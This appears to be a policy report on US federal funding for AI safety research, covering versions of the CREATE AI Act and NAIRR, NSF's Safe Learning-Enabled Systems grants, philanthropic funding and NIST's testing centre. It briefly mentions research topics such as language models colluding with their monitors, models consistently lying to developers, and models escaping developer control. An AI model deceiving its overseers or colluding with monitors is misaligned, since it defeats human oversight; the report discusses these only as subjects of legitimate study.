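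The bill was easy for committees to support because NSF had already opened the pilot by the time they voted, and a shared computing service placed no new rules on AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* reports that supporters at the House committee's meeting argued that authorizing NAIRR would let valuable research continue.

Even so, the bill moved slowly. The Senate Commerce Committee pulled it from a meeting in May 2024, as DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) reported, and approved it on 31 July by 19 votes to 7. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that it was the only bill that day to need a roll call for approval. The House Science Committee followed with a voice vote on 11 September, according to LegiScan's *US SB2714* (2024).

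By then Congress had little time left. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) rated the chances of passage in an election year as very slim, although Schumer had talked about passing AI bills in September or December. The Commerce Committee did not formally send its amended text to the full Senate until 17 December (U.S. Senate, 2024), less than three weeks before the two-year Congress ended and all its unfinished bills lapsed. The Senate often passes minor bills quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection can block this, and seven members of the committee had already voted no. The sponsors' other hope was a year-end package, but the one that congressional leaders released, also on 17 December, collapsed within days.

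### The House bill of March 2025

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, tried again in the next Congress with H.R. 2385. LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists 26 Democratic and 9 Republican sponsors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) closely follows the task force's plan. NSF would have one year to establish NAIRR and would oversee it through an office with at least three full-time employees. The office would hire a non-governmental organization to run the service. The White House would also have strong influence, because its science adviser would chair a group of agencies that would approve the operating plan and review the budget.

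NAIRR was open to researchers, teachers and students at American universities and non-profit institutions, as well as to federal agencies, federally funded research centres and small businesses that had received federal money. People working for the government of a listed foreign country, such as China or Russia, were not eligible.

The bill would require NAIRR to offer a mix of on-site and cloud computing, data, teaching materials and testbeds. NAIRR would also have to offer "structured access" to AI models through a software connection, so that a researcher could send a model thousands of questions without having a copy of it. However, the bill would not require any company to make its model available, and all these requirements are "subject to the availability of appropriations".

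The House bill contains more on safety than any later version except one draft. Its goals include support for testing and evaluating AI systems. NSF's office would have to review applications and audit research for the privacy, ethics, safety, security and trustworthiness of the AI systems that researchers built with NAIRR. The task force's criteria had covered only privacy and rights. For example, a team that wanted to train a model to break into power-grid software would also have to answer questions about safety.

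The office would take the same topics into account when it judged applications for computing time, and would give projects on them priority whenever demand exceeded supply. It would also have to ensure that "a significant percentage" of each year's computing went to projects focused mainly on these topics.

The 2025 bill comes closest to reserving anything for safety research by requiring NSF to set aside a significant percentage of computing time, but not money for salaries, for projects on certain topics. It does not define "significant". The eligible topics include privacy, ethics and anything else that shows a project "is in the public interest", which could arguably cover a search for a malaria drug. NSF could therefore meet the requirement without supporting any alignment projects.

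The bill would let NAIRR accept private donations of cash, services and property, and charge fees for use beyond a free tier.

### Two shorter texts in 2026

Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Booker introduced a new Senate bill, S. 4441, on 29 April 2026. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026), is much shorter than the House bill. It keeps the NSF office and the one-year deadline but drops the White House-led group. It reduces NAIRR's goals to two: advancing AI research, including research that uses AI, and teaching AI skills to American workers. NAIRR must still offer testbeds. The office must set up an application process, but the bill gives no criteria for choosing between applicants. The bill does not contain the words "safety", "reliability" or "privacy".

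A new provision would require the office to encourage people who develop software with NAIRR's resources to make it open source. Everyone who studies models benefits when the code for an interpretability tool is published, but a published program that reliably defeats a model's safeguards could also help attackers. The bill makes no exception for such programs, though researchers could refuse to release them because the policy would only encourage openness.

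Two months later Obernolte replaced the whole text of his bill. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), NSF must establish NAIRR only if its director determines that the pilot "is successful". The substitute does not define success or set a deadline. NSF has already chosen an operations centre for the permanent system, so its director will probably not declare the pilot a failure. But a director who wanted to save money could put off the decision indefinitely.

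The substitute also removes the share of computing for safety and other public-interest projects, the audits of research, and the goal of testing AI systems. New users would still receive training on safety, and NSF would still review NAIRR's resources for concerns about ethics, privacy, security, safety and civil rights "pursuant to section 5603". That section covers eligibility, open-source software, fees and research security, but has no standard for judging safety.

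Another change in the substitute bars any institution that operates in a "foreign country of concern", which could keep out some large universities. New York University has a campus in Shanghai, so its researchers' access might depend on whether NSF counted that campus as part of the university.

The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June by 29 votes to 0, after adding an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make NAIRR's resources interoperable. In its record of the votes, the committee described the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes". This understated the change, because the substitute removed the only computing time set aside for safety. Obernolte still presented safety as part of the bill's purpose. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he told the committee researchers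 needed these tools "to develop safe and trustworthy AI". He also worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

He may have cut the text to make agreement with the Senate easier, since the substitute repeats S. 4441's two goals almost word for word. The shorter version also lets NSF decide how much computing safety research gets, which avoids two possible problems with a fixed share. The share could go unused in a year with few good safety proposals, or applicants could relabel ordinary projects as safety research to get it. But NSF did not mention safety when it announced NAIRR's operations centre, so safety researchers have little assurance that it will support their work.

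On the same day, the committee approved another AI bill that did specify an amount. It would authorize $20 million a year for the centre at NIST that tests AI models.

### Who supports it

The supporters of S. 4441 include Indiana University, the AI Policy Network and the non-profit SeedAI, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). Industry supporters include the technology company Cognizant and three trade groups: the Information Technology Industry Council, the Business Software Alliance and TechNet. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the engineers' association IEEE-USA, SeedAI and the Information Technology Industry Council as supporters of the House bill.

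Companies have good reasons to back the idea. NAIRR would train students they could later hire, and cloud providers could sell it computing time. Pamela Whitten, Indiana University's president, emphasized wider access for university and non-profit researchers.

Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Network, made the most direct argument about safety. He said the bill would "better resource the alignment research needed to prevent the loss of control" over very capable AI systems, and called independent evaluation of models a national security imperative. Young's announcement also promised a focus on "safety, reliability, and trustworthiness". The text of S. 4441 includes neither Colson's priority nor Young's promised focus. It would allow NSF to support alignment research but not require it, so whether the bill helps that research as Colson said depends on how NSF divides the computing time.

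### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Obernolte was also working on a far larger bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft for comment before formally introducing the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines NAIRR with rules for AI companies, help for workers, cybersecurity measures and a legal basis for the testing centre at NIST.

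The rules focus on companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $50 million in revenue the year before. Federally licensed independent organizations would audit these companies and judge how well they manage "catastrophic risk". The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will cause death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to cause this harm by helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The draft also protects whistleblowers.

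In return, the federal government would take over regulation of AI model development, on which states have been writing their own laws. Section 121 covers the "federalization" of these laws. According to Roll Call, it would preempt, or override, many state AI laws.

Section 423 contains the NAIRR plan, largely as it appeared in the House bill of March 2025, including the White House-led group, the NSF office and the audits of research. It also keeps the "significant percentage" of computing, but narrows the named topics to the safety and security of AI systems. That is closer to what safety researchers need than the original list, though other projects in the public interest still qualify.

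The draft would also open NAIRR to more companies by admitting any private firm less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees, even if it had never received federal funding. A start-up building powerful models could therefore compete with academics for the same processors. The 2025 bill required NAIRR's fees to keep research as its primary purpose, but section 423 omits that condition. Like the other versions, the draft does not authorize any sum.

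The table compares the four texts in order of date.

| | H.R. 2385, March 2025 | S. 4441, April 2026 | Section 423, early June 2026 | House substitute, late June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | NSF office and a White House-led group | NSF office | NSF office and a White House-led group | NSF director, with an interagency committee |
| Deadline for NSF | One year | One year | One year | None; depends on the pilot's success |
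| Safety review | Applications, resources and research | None | Applications, resources and research | Resources only |
| Computing share that includes safety | "Significant percentage" | None | "Significant percentage" | None |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None | None |

Preemption could help or hurt NAIRR's chances of becoming law. Companies that dislike following different rules in each state will probably lobby harder for the package than anyone lobbies for university computing. But overriding state laws is far more controversial than giving students access to computing power. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The new draft has a better chance than the moratorium did, because it offers federal safety rules in exchange. It would still probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and a bill this broad has to satisfy many committees.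 One related bill, H.R. 8516, went to seven House committees in April 2026, according to LegiScan.

Pairing NAIRR with a larger, controversial bill probably hurts its chances more than it helps, since the NAIRR bill already has unanimous committee support. Obernolte reduced the risk by moving H.R. 2385 separately, so NAIRR can still pass if the larger bill fails. The remaining risk is that party leaders hold back the popular bill to win votes for the package.

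Safety researchers would face a trade-off even if the package passed. Russell and Bengio had both argued that regulation would push companies to spend more on safety research. If the federal audits were weaker than the state laws they replaced, companies might cut that spending by more than the value of the researchers' share of NAIRR's computing time. Strong audits could instead increase company spending and create demand for the testing methods that academics develop.

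### Progress since June 2026

As of 2 September 2026, LegiScan listed no action on H.R. 2385 after the committee's vote. In mid-June, AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* showed S. 4441 still at the first stage, introduction. If Congress passes neither bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce the legislation a third time.

Adding the CREATE AI Act to a larger bill might be the quickest way to pass it. Congress passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 as part of that year's defence authorization act. The Initiative Act set up the NAIRR task force, and every version of the CREATE AI Act would amend it. Congress passes a defence bill every year, and the sponsors often accept uncontroversial additions. A short NAIRR bill with no price tag and no opposition in committee could plausibly be one of them. Section 121, which would override state laws, would be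 much harder to add without drawing attention.

### What would change for a safety researcher

If Congress enacted the substitute and kept NAIRR's appropriation at $30 million, a researcher studying why models deceive their users would apply to the same operations centre as before, for about the same amount of computing. NSF does not need the new law to run the pilot, which it already does under its general powers. The main benefit would be that once NSF had established NAIRR under the statute, a later administration could not simply abolish it, though Congress could still cut its funding to almost nothing.

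The March 2025 text or section 423 would make more difference. If NSF treated 20 percent as "significant" and spent the whole $30 million on processors, the share would come to about 9 to 11.5 million GPU-hours a year at the task force's implied price. That equals 1,000 to 1,300 GPUs running nonstop. Safety projects could receive all of this time, or none if NSF favoured other topics on the list. Priority in busy periods could be worth more than the share because it would apply to all the computing time researchers compete for.

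The bill's new legal duties would also cost money. Depending on the version, NSF or its contractor would have to publish annual reports, train users, audit research, support advisory committees and build a library of shared data. If the budget stayed flat, the same $30 million would have to pay for both this work and the processors. Widder's complaint about laws that give NSF obligations without money would apply here too, on a smaller scale.

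Contributions from other federal agencies and from outside the government, which all four texts provide for, might make up the difference. The Energy Department, for example, could lend time on its supercomputers without any increase in NSF's budget. All four texts also allow NSF or its contractor to charge fees, but these would help safety researchers less. NSF would have to fit the free tier to the money available, and a research group without a large grant could not afford much beyond it.

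Supporters could have strengthened the bill by including the task force's figure of $440 million a year. Appropriators could have ignored the figure, as they largely ignored the CHIPS and Science Act's targets for NSF, but NAIRR's advocates would have had an official target to cite each year. Leaving it out probably made the unanimous vote easier to win, because members could support NAIRR without committing to any level of spending.

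## NSF's research programs on AI safety

NSF's clearest investment in AI safety research is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), the "small program" that Russell mentioned to the Senate. NSF opened it in February 2023, eleven weeks before Marcus testified, and planned to award $20 million over two years. Private donors supplied about a quarter of that. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF does not appear to have opened a successor.

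### What SLES would fund

NSF's call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) concerned systems with a machine learning component, such as a car that uses a neural network to recognize pedestrians. Developers usually test the component on a fixed set of examples, so it can score well and still fail in conditions the examples didn't include, such as a snowstorm. The call sought designs that stay safe in extreme conditions and ways to notice when a system already in use starts behaving strangely. It also invited interpretability research, meaning methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. The failures NSF wanted to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a fair description of misalignment. For example, an AI system told to reduce customer complaints might do so efficiently by deleting them.

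NSF excluded from SLES any project that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so SLES could not support work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a language model's safeguards, or on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data. This left little in SLES for researchers who were mainly worried about people misusing AI. NSF may have excluded security research because it has long funded computer security through other programs.

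NSF required applicants to explain how they would show that their system was safe, and returned without review any proposal missing one of four sections. A team proposing a delivery drone steered by a neural network, for example, would describe the network under "Components" and explain why it suited the drone. The "Rationale" would state in plain language what safety meant, such as the drone never coming within two metres of a person, and why this mattered. The "Safety Plan" would give the conditions under which the drone would keep that distance, such as wind below a certain speed, and a method for checking that it did. The "Validation" section would describe the simulations and prototypes the team would use to test the claim. Applicants for the larger grants also had to experiment on a real system.

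NSF accepted mathematical proof, analysis backed by experiments, or both. It conceded that a guarantee covering every possible input might be impossible. A team could instead show that its system was safe under realistic but deliberately pessimistic conditions.

These rules suit a drone better than a chatbot, because engineers can measure the distance between a drone and a person, but a harmful answer is much harder to define precisely. A researcher who wanted only to measure how often language models deceive users would have struggled to write the "Safety Plan". The requirements excluded vague promises, but probably also some exploratory work on alignment.

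All SLES money counts as AI safety funding under the stated-purpose rule. NSF justified the program by citing the use of AI in high-stakes settings such as medicine and criminal justice, and every applicant had to explain why the safety property was critical. The rule also covers research on harms smaller than those that worried Bengio.

### The donors and the awards

SLES offered grants of two sizes: up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to make at most five of the smaller awards and four of the larger ones at each deadline, which would cost $10 million if every team received the maximum. The largest grant was less than the $1.6 million that the NAIRR task force gave as the cost of training one language model with 1.5 billion parameters, so SLES researchers who worked on language models would mostly have to use models that others had trained.

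NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks from AI among other causes, and Good Ventures, a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. This was probably the two organizations' combined contribution, in which case the other $15 million of the planned $20 million was federal money.

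NSF alone decided which projects to fund. The donors could observe the reviews, read them without the reviewers' names, and would receive information from the researchers' progress reports. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal. The donors therefore mostly influenced the subject of the program, which NSF said reflected the partners' joint goals.

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than it had planned. The total for the second round is less clear. The University of Illinois received $800,000 for work on language models (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). A project on robots that help older people stay in their homes received $1,499,417 (University of New Hampshire, *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*). CPS-VO lists two more second-round projects without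 amounts, one at Purdue University on self-driving cars in near-collisions and one led by Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech.

| Round | Proposals due | Planned | Known awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 May 2023 | $10 million, about 9 projects | $10.9 million, 11 projects |
| Second | 16 January 2024 | $10 million, about 9 projects | At least 4 projects; $2.3 million for two of them |

The known amounts add up to $13.2 million. If NSF spent what it had planned for the second round, SLES awarded about $20.9 million in all.

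Most of the first-round money went to research on machines that move or control things. A University of Virginia team would stress-test self-driving software with rare but realistic traffic situations and correct the failures it found. Princeton researchers would build a supervisor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work on power systems. According to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, Augusta and the University of Nebraska planned to test their methods on small self-driving cars, and Augusta's share of the project was $270,913 over three years.

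Only two of the 11 projects were clearly about generative AI. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray from their intended behaviour. A team from UCLA and Illinois planned to assess and enforce safety constraints on AI systems that generate sequences, partly to align them with human values.

According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most researchers SLES funded had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. The organizers of the researchers' February 2025 meeting in Philadelphia wanted other perspectives, so they also invited people who worked on machine learning theory and language models.

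### How three of the projects work

A University of Pennsylvania team is studying reinforcement learning, in which a machine, such as a robot, learns by trial and error. The team wants mathematical guarantees that the machine will stay within safety limits even though it relies on an imperfect neural network to perceive its surroundings. The word "conformal" in the project's title refers to conformal prediction, a way to put a reliable margin of error around a model's output.

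Suppose a robot estimates its distance from the nearest person. Researchers compare its estimates with the true distances in 99 cases and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To be right at least 95 percent of the time, they take the 95th error. In general, with *n* cases and an acceptable failure rate of *α*, they take the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. If the 95th error is 30 centimetres, the robot keeps an extra 30 centimetres away from people. The method works for any neural network, even if nobody understands why the network makes mistakes.

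The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the 99 old ones. The workshop report calls such statistical methods "brittle" when conditions change, so margins measured in a bright office may be unreliable in a smoky corridor. The guarantee also covers only one measurement at a time. A robot that makes ten measurements a second could have an error larger than the margin every two seconds and still meet a 95 percent guarantee. To be useful, the method has to cover the robot's whole path, which is harder.

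**A backup controller.** Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois leads a project on autonomous systems with colleagues there and at the University of South Carolina, as Tucker reported for her department. The team is developing "Data-enabled Simplex". In the older Simplex design, a capable but unproven controller flies an aircraft most of the time. If the aircraft nears the edge of a region known to be safe, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

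The "guaranteed tubes" in the project's title are regions around a planned path. If engineers can prove that wind and other disturbances will never push the aircraft more than a metre off course, they only need to choose a path with more than a metre of clear space on every side. This is difficult for a system that keeps learning, because the proof has to remain valid as the system changes. The Illinois team wants its system to adapt to unexpected changes and unknown obstacles without losing the guarantee.

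A chatbot has no close equivalent of the verified controller. It can refuse to answer, but someone still has to decide when it should.

**Consistency in language models.** Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, also at Illinois, received their $800,000 for research closer to what Marcus had asked for. They want a model to recognize unfamiliar situations and respond appropriately, give logically consistent answers in similar contexts, and serve the user's objectives, especially by not giving false or misleading information. Adams reports their example of a patient who gets a wrong answer to a medical question and, as a result, the wrong treatment.

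Developers often pay people to judge a model's answers, which is slow, and the judges disagree. Zhao and Zhang propose to compute safety scores automatically using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. As with reshaping a pile of sand, the effort depends on how much has to move and how far. Suppose researchers put the same medical question to a model in two different wordings, 100 times each. If 90 answers to each wording recommend rest, little has to move and the score is good. If 90 answers to the second wording recommend surgery instead, much more has to move and the score is poor, because the model is inconsistent.

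A model can also be consistently wrong, so the researchers plan to compare its answers with documents from the internet. That helps only if the documents are correct. If a model's parameters are public, the researchers would use the scores to train it further; otherwise, they would try to improve its answers through repeated prompting.

This project is about errors more than loss of control. A model that told its developers a consistent lie might score well on the second condition, and internet documents would not show what it was planning. Still, automatic measures of false answers would help researchers who study deception.

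These accounts of the three projects describe plans, not results. According to the workshop report, tools that could prove a neural network safe existed in early 2025, but they scaled badly to large networks, and researchers found it difficult to prove strong limits on the behaviour of language models. SLES had called for rigorous evidence of safety while the most widely used AI systems were becoming too large for the most rigorous methods.

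### Safety research outside SLES

NSF also pays for safety research through grants without a safety label. FindGrants, a site that republishes federal award descriptions, lists an NSF project to develop an open, standardized way of evaluating the safety of language models. According to the description, the concerns are misuse and harmful content, and the fields where people use these models include national security. The project also covers manipulation by hostile users, which SLES excluded.

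The AI institutes are harder to classify. NSF funds these multi-university centres to study AI and its uses, and one of them, ACTION, concentrates on cyber threats. Defending computer networks with AI is an application of AI, so ACTION's budget cannot all be counted as safety funding. However, ACTION helped to pay for *SoSBench* (2025), which is safety research because it tests how well language models' safeguards hold up in six scientific fields. The researchers also thank the Navy, the Air Force, DARPA, NASA and two private funders, among others, so NSF's share of the cost cannot be separated.

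In May 2024 NSF and the Energy Department chose projects for a national research pilot on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This was probably the NAIRR pilot, in which case the researchers received computing time rather than salaries. Drexel Magazine lists five goals, including testing AI systems, making them less vulnerable to attack and aligning them with "societal values and safety concerns". Drexel University's project would use brain-inspired algorithms to make language models easier to understand and oversee. Projects on testing or alignment would count as safety research, but not those that only made a model more accurate. This account is better evidence of safety work on NAIRR than NSF's later descriptions of the pilot, although it doesn't show how much of the computing went to safety.

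The Philadelphia workshop might have led to a larger program. The participants proposed a research agenda that would make safety a main goal of AI design from the start and bring together specialists in human-AI interaction, machine learning theory, language models and formal methods. One of their four working groups covered attacks and defences. They argued that government should fund the research because safety is hard to profit from, so companies give it less priority.

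That argument is weaker for much of what SLES funded. A company that sells self-driving cars loses customers and pays damages when they crash, so it has strong reasons to study how to prevent crashes. The case for public funding is stronger when the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, as it would if an AI system helped someone make a weapon. But even a car company has little reason to share its verification methods with competitors, whereas university researchers normally publish theirs.

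NSF's web page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (SLES) now marks the program as archived. Researchers can keep spending their SLES grants for several years. The two second-round projects on CPS-VO's list run until September 2027. Zhao and Zhang said in 2024 that they would ask NSF for further support when their grant ended. Unless NSF revives SLES, they will have to compete for that support in a program with broader aims.

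### Congress and the Workforce for AI Trust Act

Congress appears never to have directed NSF to spend a specific amount on AI safety, either in law or in an explanatory statement. The closest it came was in FY2026, when the Senate committee supported interpretability research but specified no amount for it. Congress could have specified one, as it did that year when it directed $30 million to NAIRR.

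SLES did not depend on any such instruction. NSF's general authority to support science was enough, and the agency could also accept the donors' money. NSF could therefore start the program before most of Congress was thinking about AI safety. It could also let the program end without asking anyone, and appropriators' tables had no line that would show them it was missing.

The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) could give NSF a legal duty related to safety. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June 2026, the same day as the CREATE AI Act. Its official aim is to help multidisciplinary teams develop "safe and trustworthy" AI systems (U.S. Congress, *Workforce for AI Trust Act*, 2026). NSF would support fellowships, workshops and skills training for people who build, evaluate and govern such systems (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9334, Workforce for AI Trust Act*). NIST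 would draw up a national framework of the tasks, knowledge and skills that work with AI requires.

Roll Call reported no votes against the bill. The committee adopted an amendment to support independent testing and evaluation of AI (Rep. Foushee's office, 2026). Another amendment added research on how AI affects jobs, local economies and consumer costs (Rep. Sykes's office, *Rep. Sykes Secures Adoption of Workforce Amendment*, 2026).

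The bill would mainly pay for training, and only some of it, such as teaching fellows to test models for dangerous capabilities, would count as safety funding. Teaching them to audit a bank's software for privacy violations would not. The amendment on independent testing comes closest to safety research, and the one on jobs has little to do with it. The committee's summary gives no dollar amount, so the fellowships might have to compete for money with existing research grants, possibly including safety grants.

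Training more AI safety specialists would still help. Few university departments have any, and a large research program would need specialists both to do the research and to review proposals. But a fellowship is of limited use if there are no grants to apply for when it ends.

### The safety share of NSF's AI spending

In FY2023 NSF spent more than $800 million on AI-related activities, including about 500 new projects, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The $10 million a year planned for SLES is about 1.3 percent of that. If the donors' $5 million was spread evenly over the two years, NSF's own contribution was $7.5 million a year, or 0.9 percent.

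The percentages are slightly higher for FY2024. President Trump's FY2026 request of $655.2 million for AI was 3.1 percent above FY2024 spending, which was therefore about $636 million. SLES was 1.6 percent of that with the donations and 1.2 percent without them. The two totals probably cover different things, since NSF is unlikely to have cut AI research by a fifth in one year.

The share is much smaller under a stricter definition of safety that counts only the two projects on generative AI. At the average first-round award of about $1 million, the two would have cost about $2 million, or a quarter of 1 percent of NSF's AI spending in FY2023. At the maximum grant, they would have cost $3 million, less than half of 1 percent.

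These shares may be too low, mainly because they leave out safety research that NSF funded outside SLES. Nobody has published a total for that research. If NSF spent three times as much on safety through its other programs as through SLES, which is only a guess, the total would have been $40 million a year, or 5 percent of the $800 million. To reach the one third that Bengio, Russell and others proposed, NSF would have needed about $267 million for safety in FY2023, nearly 27 times what it planned for SLES.

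The best-supported estimate is that NSF's dedicated safety program, SLES, received 1 to 2 percent of the agency's AI money in each of those two years. The share for safety research across all NSF programs may have been several percent. Public records show no new SLES awards since then. Other NSF programs may have made up some of the difference, but Russell had asked for far more than SLES, and the program instead closed to new proposals less than six months after he testified.

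### What philanthropy offers

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expects to award roughly $40 million through a single call for technical AI safety research, according to a listing by Granted AI, which sells services to grant applicants. That is twice the planned budget of SLES over both its rounds and eight times the $5 million grant to NSF. The funder says it may spend substantially more if it receives enough good applications.

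Coefficient Giving also wants research on different subjects from SLES, namely alignment, interpretability and ways to control advanced AI systems. Faculty at Ohio State University have received more than $800,000 from it, about as much as one of the smaller SLES grants. Part of the money is for studying whether language models might collude with the systems that monitor them, according to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*. Researchers on a project like that would find it difficult to promise the end-to-end safety guarantee that SLES required.

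Coefficient Giving has no fixed deadline, so a researcher whose SLES grant is running out can apply at any time. But a field that relies heavily on one donor is vulnerable if that donor changes its priorities, and researchers whose ideas the donor dislikes have few other sources of funding. NSF's outside reviewers and public calls for proposals could reduce these risks somewhat. A larger SLES could also have made the field less dependent on the private money that Russell described to the Senate.

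## Federal money for testing AI models at NIST

SLES closed to new proposals in 2024, but NIST's centre for testing AI models has stayed open. Since FY2024 Congress has let NIST spend up to $10 million a year on the centre, about as much as NSF planned to award each year through SLES. The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

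### What the centre does

CAISI measures what advanced AI models can do, including hacking and other things that could threaten national security. It tests some models with their developers, who take part voluntarily, and writes guidance that companies don't have to follow. In late 2025 it published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, with leading American models.

To measure hacking ability, testers might build a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses, tell a model to break in, and count how often it succeeds. If a model fails all 20 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After *n* failures in a row, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so testers need about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is below 1 percent. Each attempt may take hours of computing, and testers have to start again when a company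 releases a new model. A model may also fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, so the work needs people who know these systems well, most of whom could earn far more at an AI company.

This work is safety research, but it differs from the alignment research that Russell and Bengio wanted Congress to fund. A test can show that a model is able to deceive its users, but it doesn't make the model more honest. The centre does little for university laboratories, because its budget pays mainly for work inside the government. Of the requests that witnesses made in 2023, it comes closest to meeting Amodei's request for money to measure AI systems. It only partly provides the safety review that Marcus wanted, because it can't require a company to submit a model or keep a model off the market.

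Some of CAISI's work is not safety research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in early 2026 that the centre should focus on standards, which would help AI spread across many industries. A standard that lets two companies' AI systems exchange data makes both easier to sell without necessarily making either safer. Without a breakdown of the centre's spending, its $10 million a year can only be treated as an upper limit on what it spends on safety research.

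### Ten million dollars a year

Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre. It didn't need to, because NIST has worked on measurement and standards for more than a century and pays for that work from a broad research account. In the explanatory statement for FY2024, the Appropriations Committees recognized the centre, then a new institute, and allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on it. The full-year stopgap law extended the arrangement through FY2025. NIST's overall budget was cut by more than 10 percent over the same two years, according to a May 2025 letter to senators from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other organizations.

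In March 2024, NIST requested an additional $47.7 million for all its AI research, standards and testing in FY2025, including the institute's work. The stopgap law did not provide the increase, and the 24 organizations urged the Senate to fund it in FY2026. They included Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded. Unlike Russell's testimony, their letter included a specific sum and went to the senators in charge of NIST's appropriation.

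They got at most part of what they wanted. The FY2026 explanatory statement, as Federal Budget IQ quotes it, called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, a minimum rather than the maximum ARI had described. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $56.0 million for AI in FY2026. The increase was almost certainly less than $47.7 million, because a full increase would mean that NIST had only $8.3 million for AI the year before, less than the institute alone was allowed to spend.

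The FY2026 statement again set a maximum of $10 million for CAISI and no minimum. News reports often say that the centre "received" $10 million in each of the three years, which is accurate only if NIST spent the full amount. Even then, inflation would have reduced what the money could buy.

NIST's main research account grew by $392 million in FY2026, but $405 million of the account was for projects that individual members of Congress had selected. The rest of the account fell from $857 million to $844 million, and the number of positions the account supported fell from 2,675 to 2,450.

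The table separates money for the centre from money for NIST's other work.

| Fiscal year | Sum | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement | The centre |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more | Requested, not provided | All NIST work on AI |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million | Extended by the stopgap law | The centre |
| 2026 | At least $55 million | Explanatory statement | All NIST work on AI |
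| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Explanatory statement | The centre |
| 2027 | $73.0 million | Requested | All NIST work on AI |
| 2027 | $725 million | House committee bill | NIST research, apart from members' projects |
| 2027 | $1.1 billion | Senate committee bill | All of NIST |
| 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorization approved in a House committee | The centre |

In its FY2027 budget request, NIST asked for $16.1 million to add 34 positions to its AI work, or about $472,000 per position including equipment and other costs. As a rough guide, $10 million would support about 21 people at that rate, $20 million about 42 and $100 million about 212. Specialists in testing the most advanced models may cost more because they need a lot of computing.

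### The House Science Committee's vote

On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law, the same day it approved the CREATE AI Act. The bill, Jay Obernolte's H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, or $120 million in all. It would also change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

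The committee approved the $20 million in Obernolte's bill, though he thought it "insufficient" for the responsibilities the bill would give the centre. Roll Call reports that he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed, and he expected to have a better idea when the bill was ready for the House floor. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also favoured more than $20 million, but he wanted to authorize the centre "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". He may have feared that a larger sum would lose the bill Republican votes. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

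Obernolte's uncertainty was a weak reason to keep the lower figure. If Congress had authorized $100 million, the Appropriations Committees could still have given the centre $30 million or $50 million as its needs became clearer. The lower figure could even do harm. No statute now limits the centre's funding, but if the bill became law unchanged, a House member could object to any appropriation above $20 million until FY2032.

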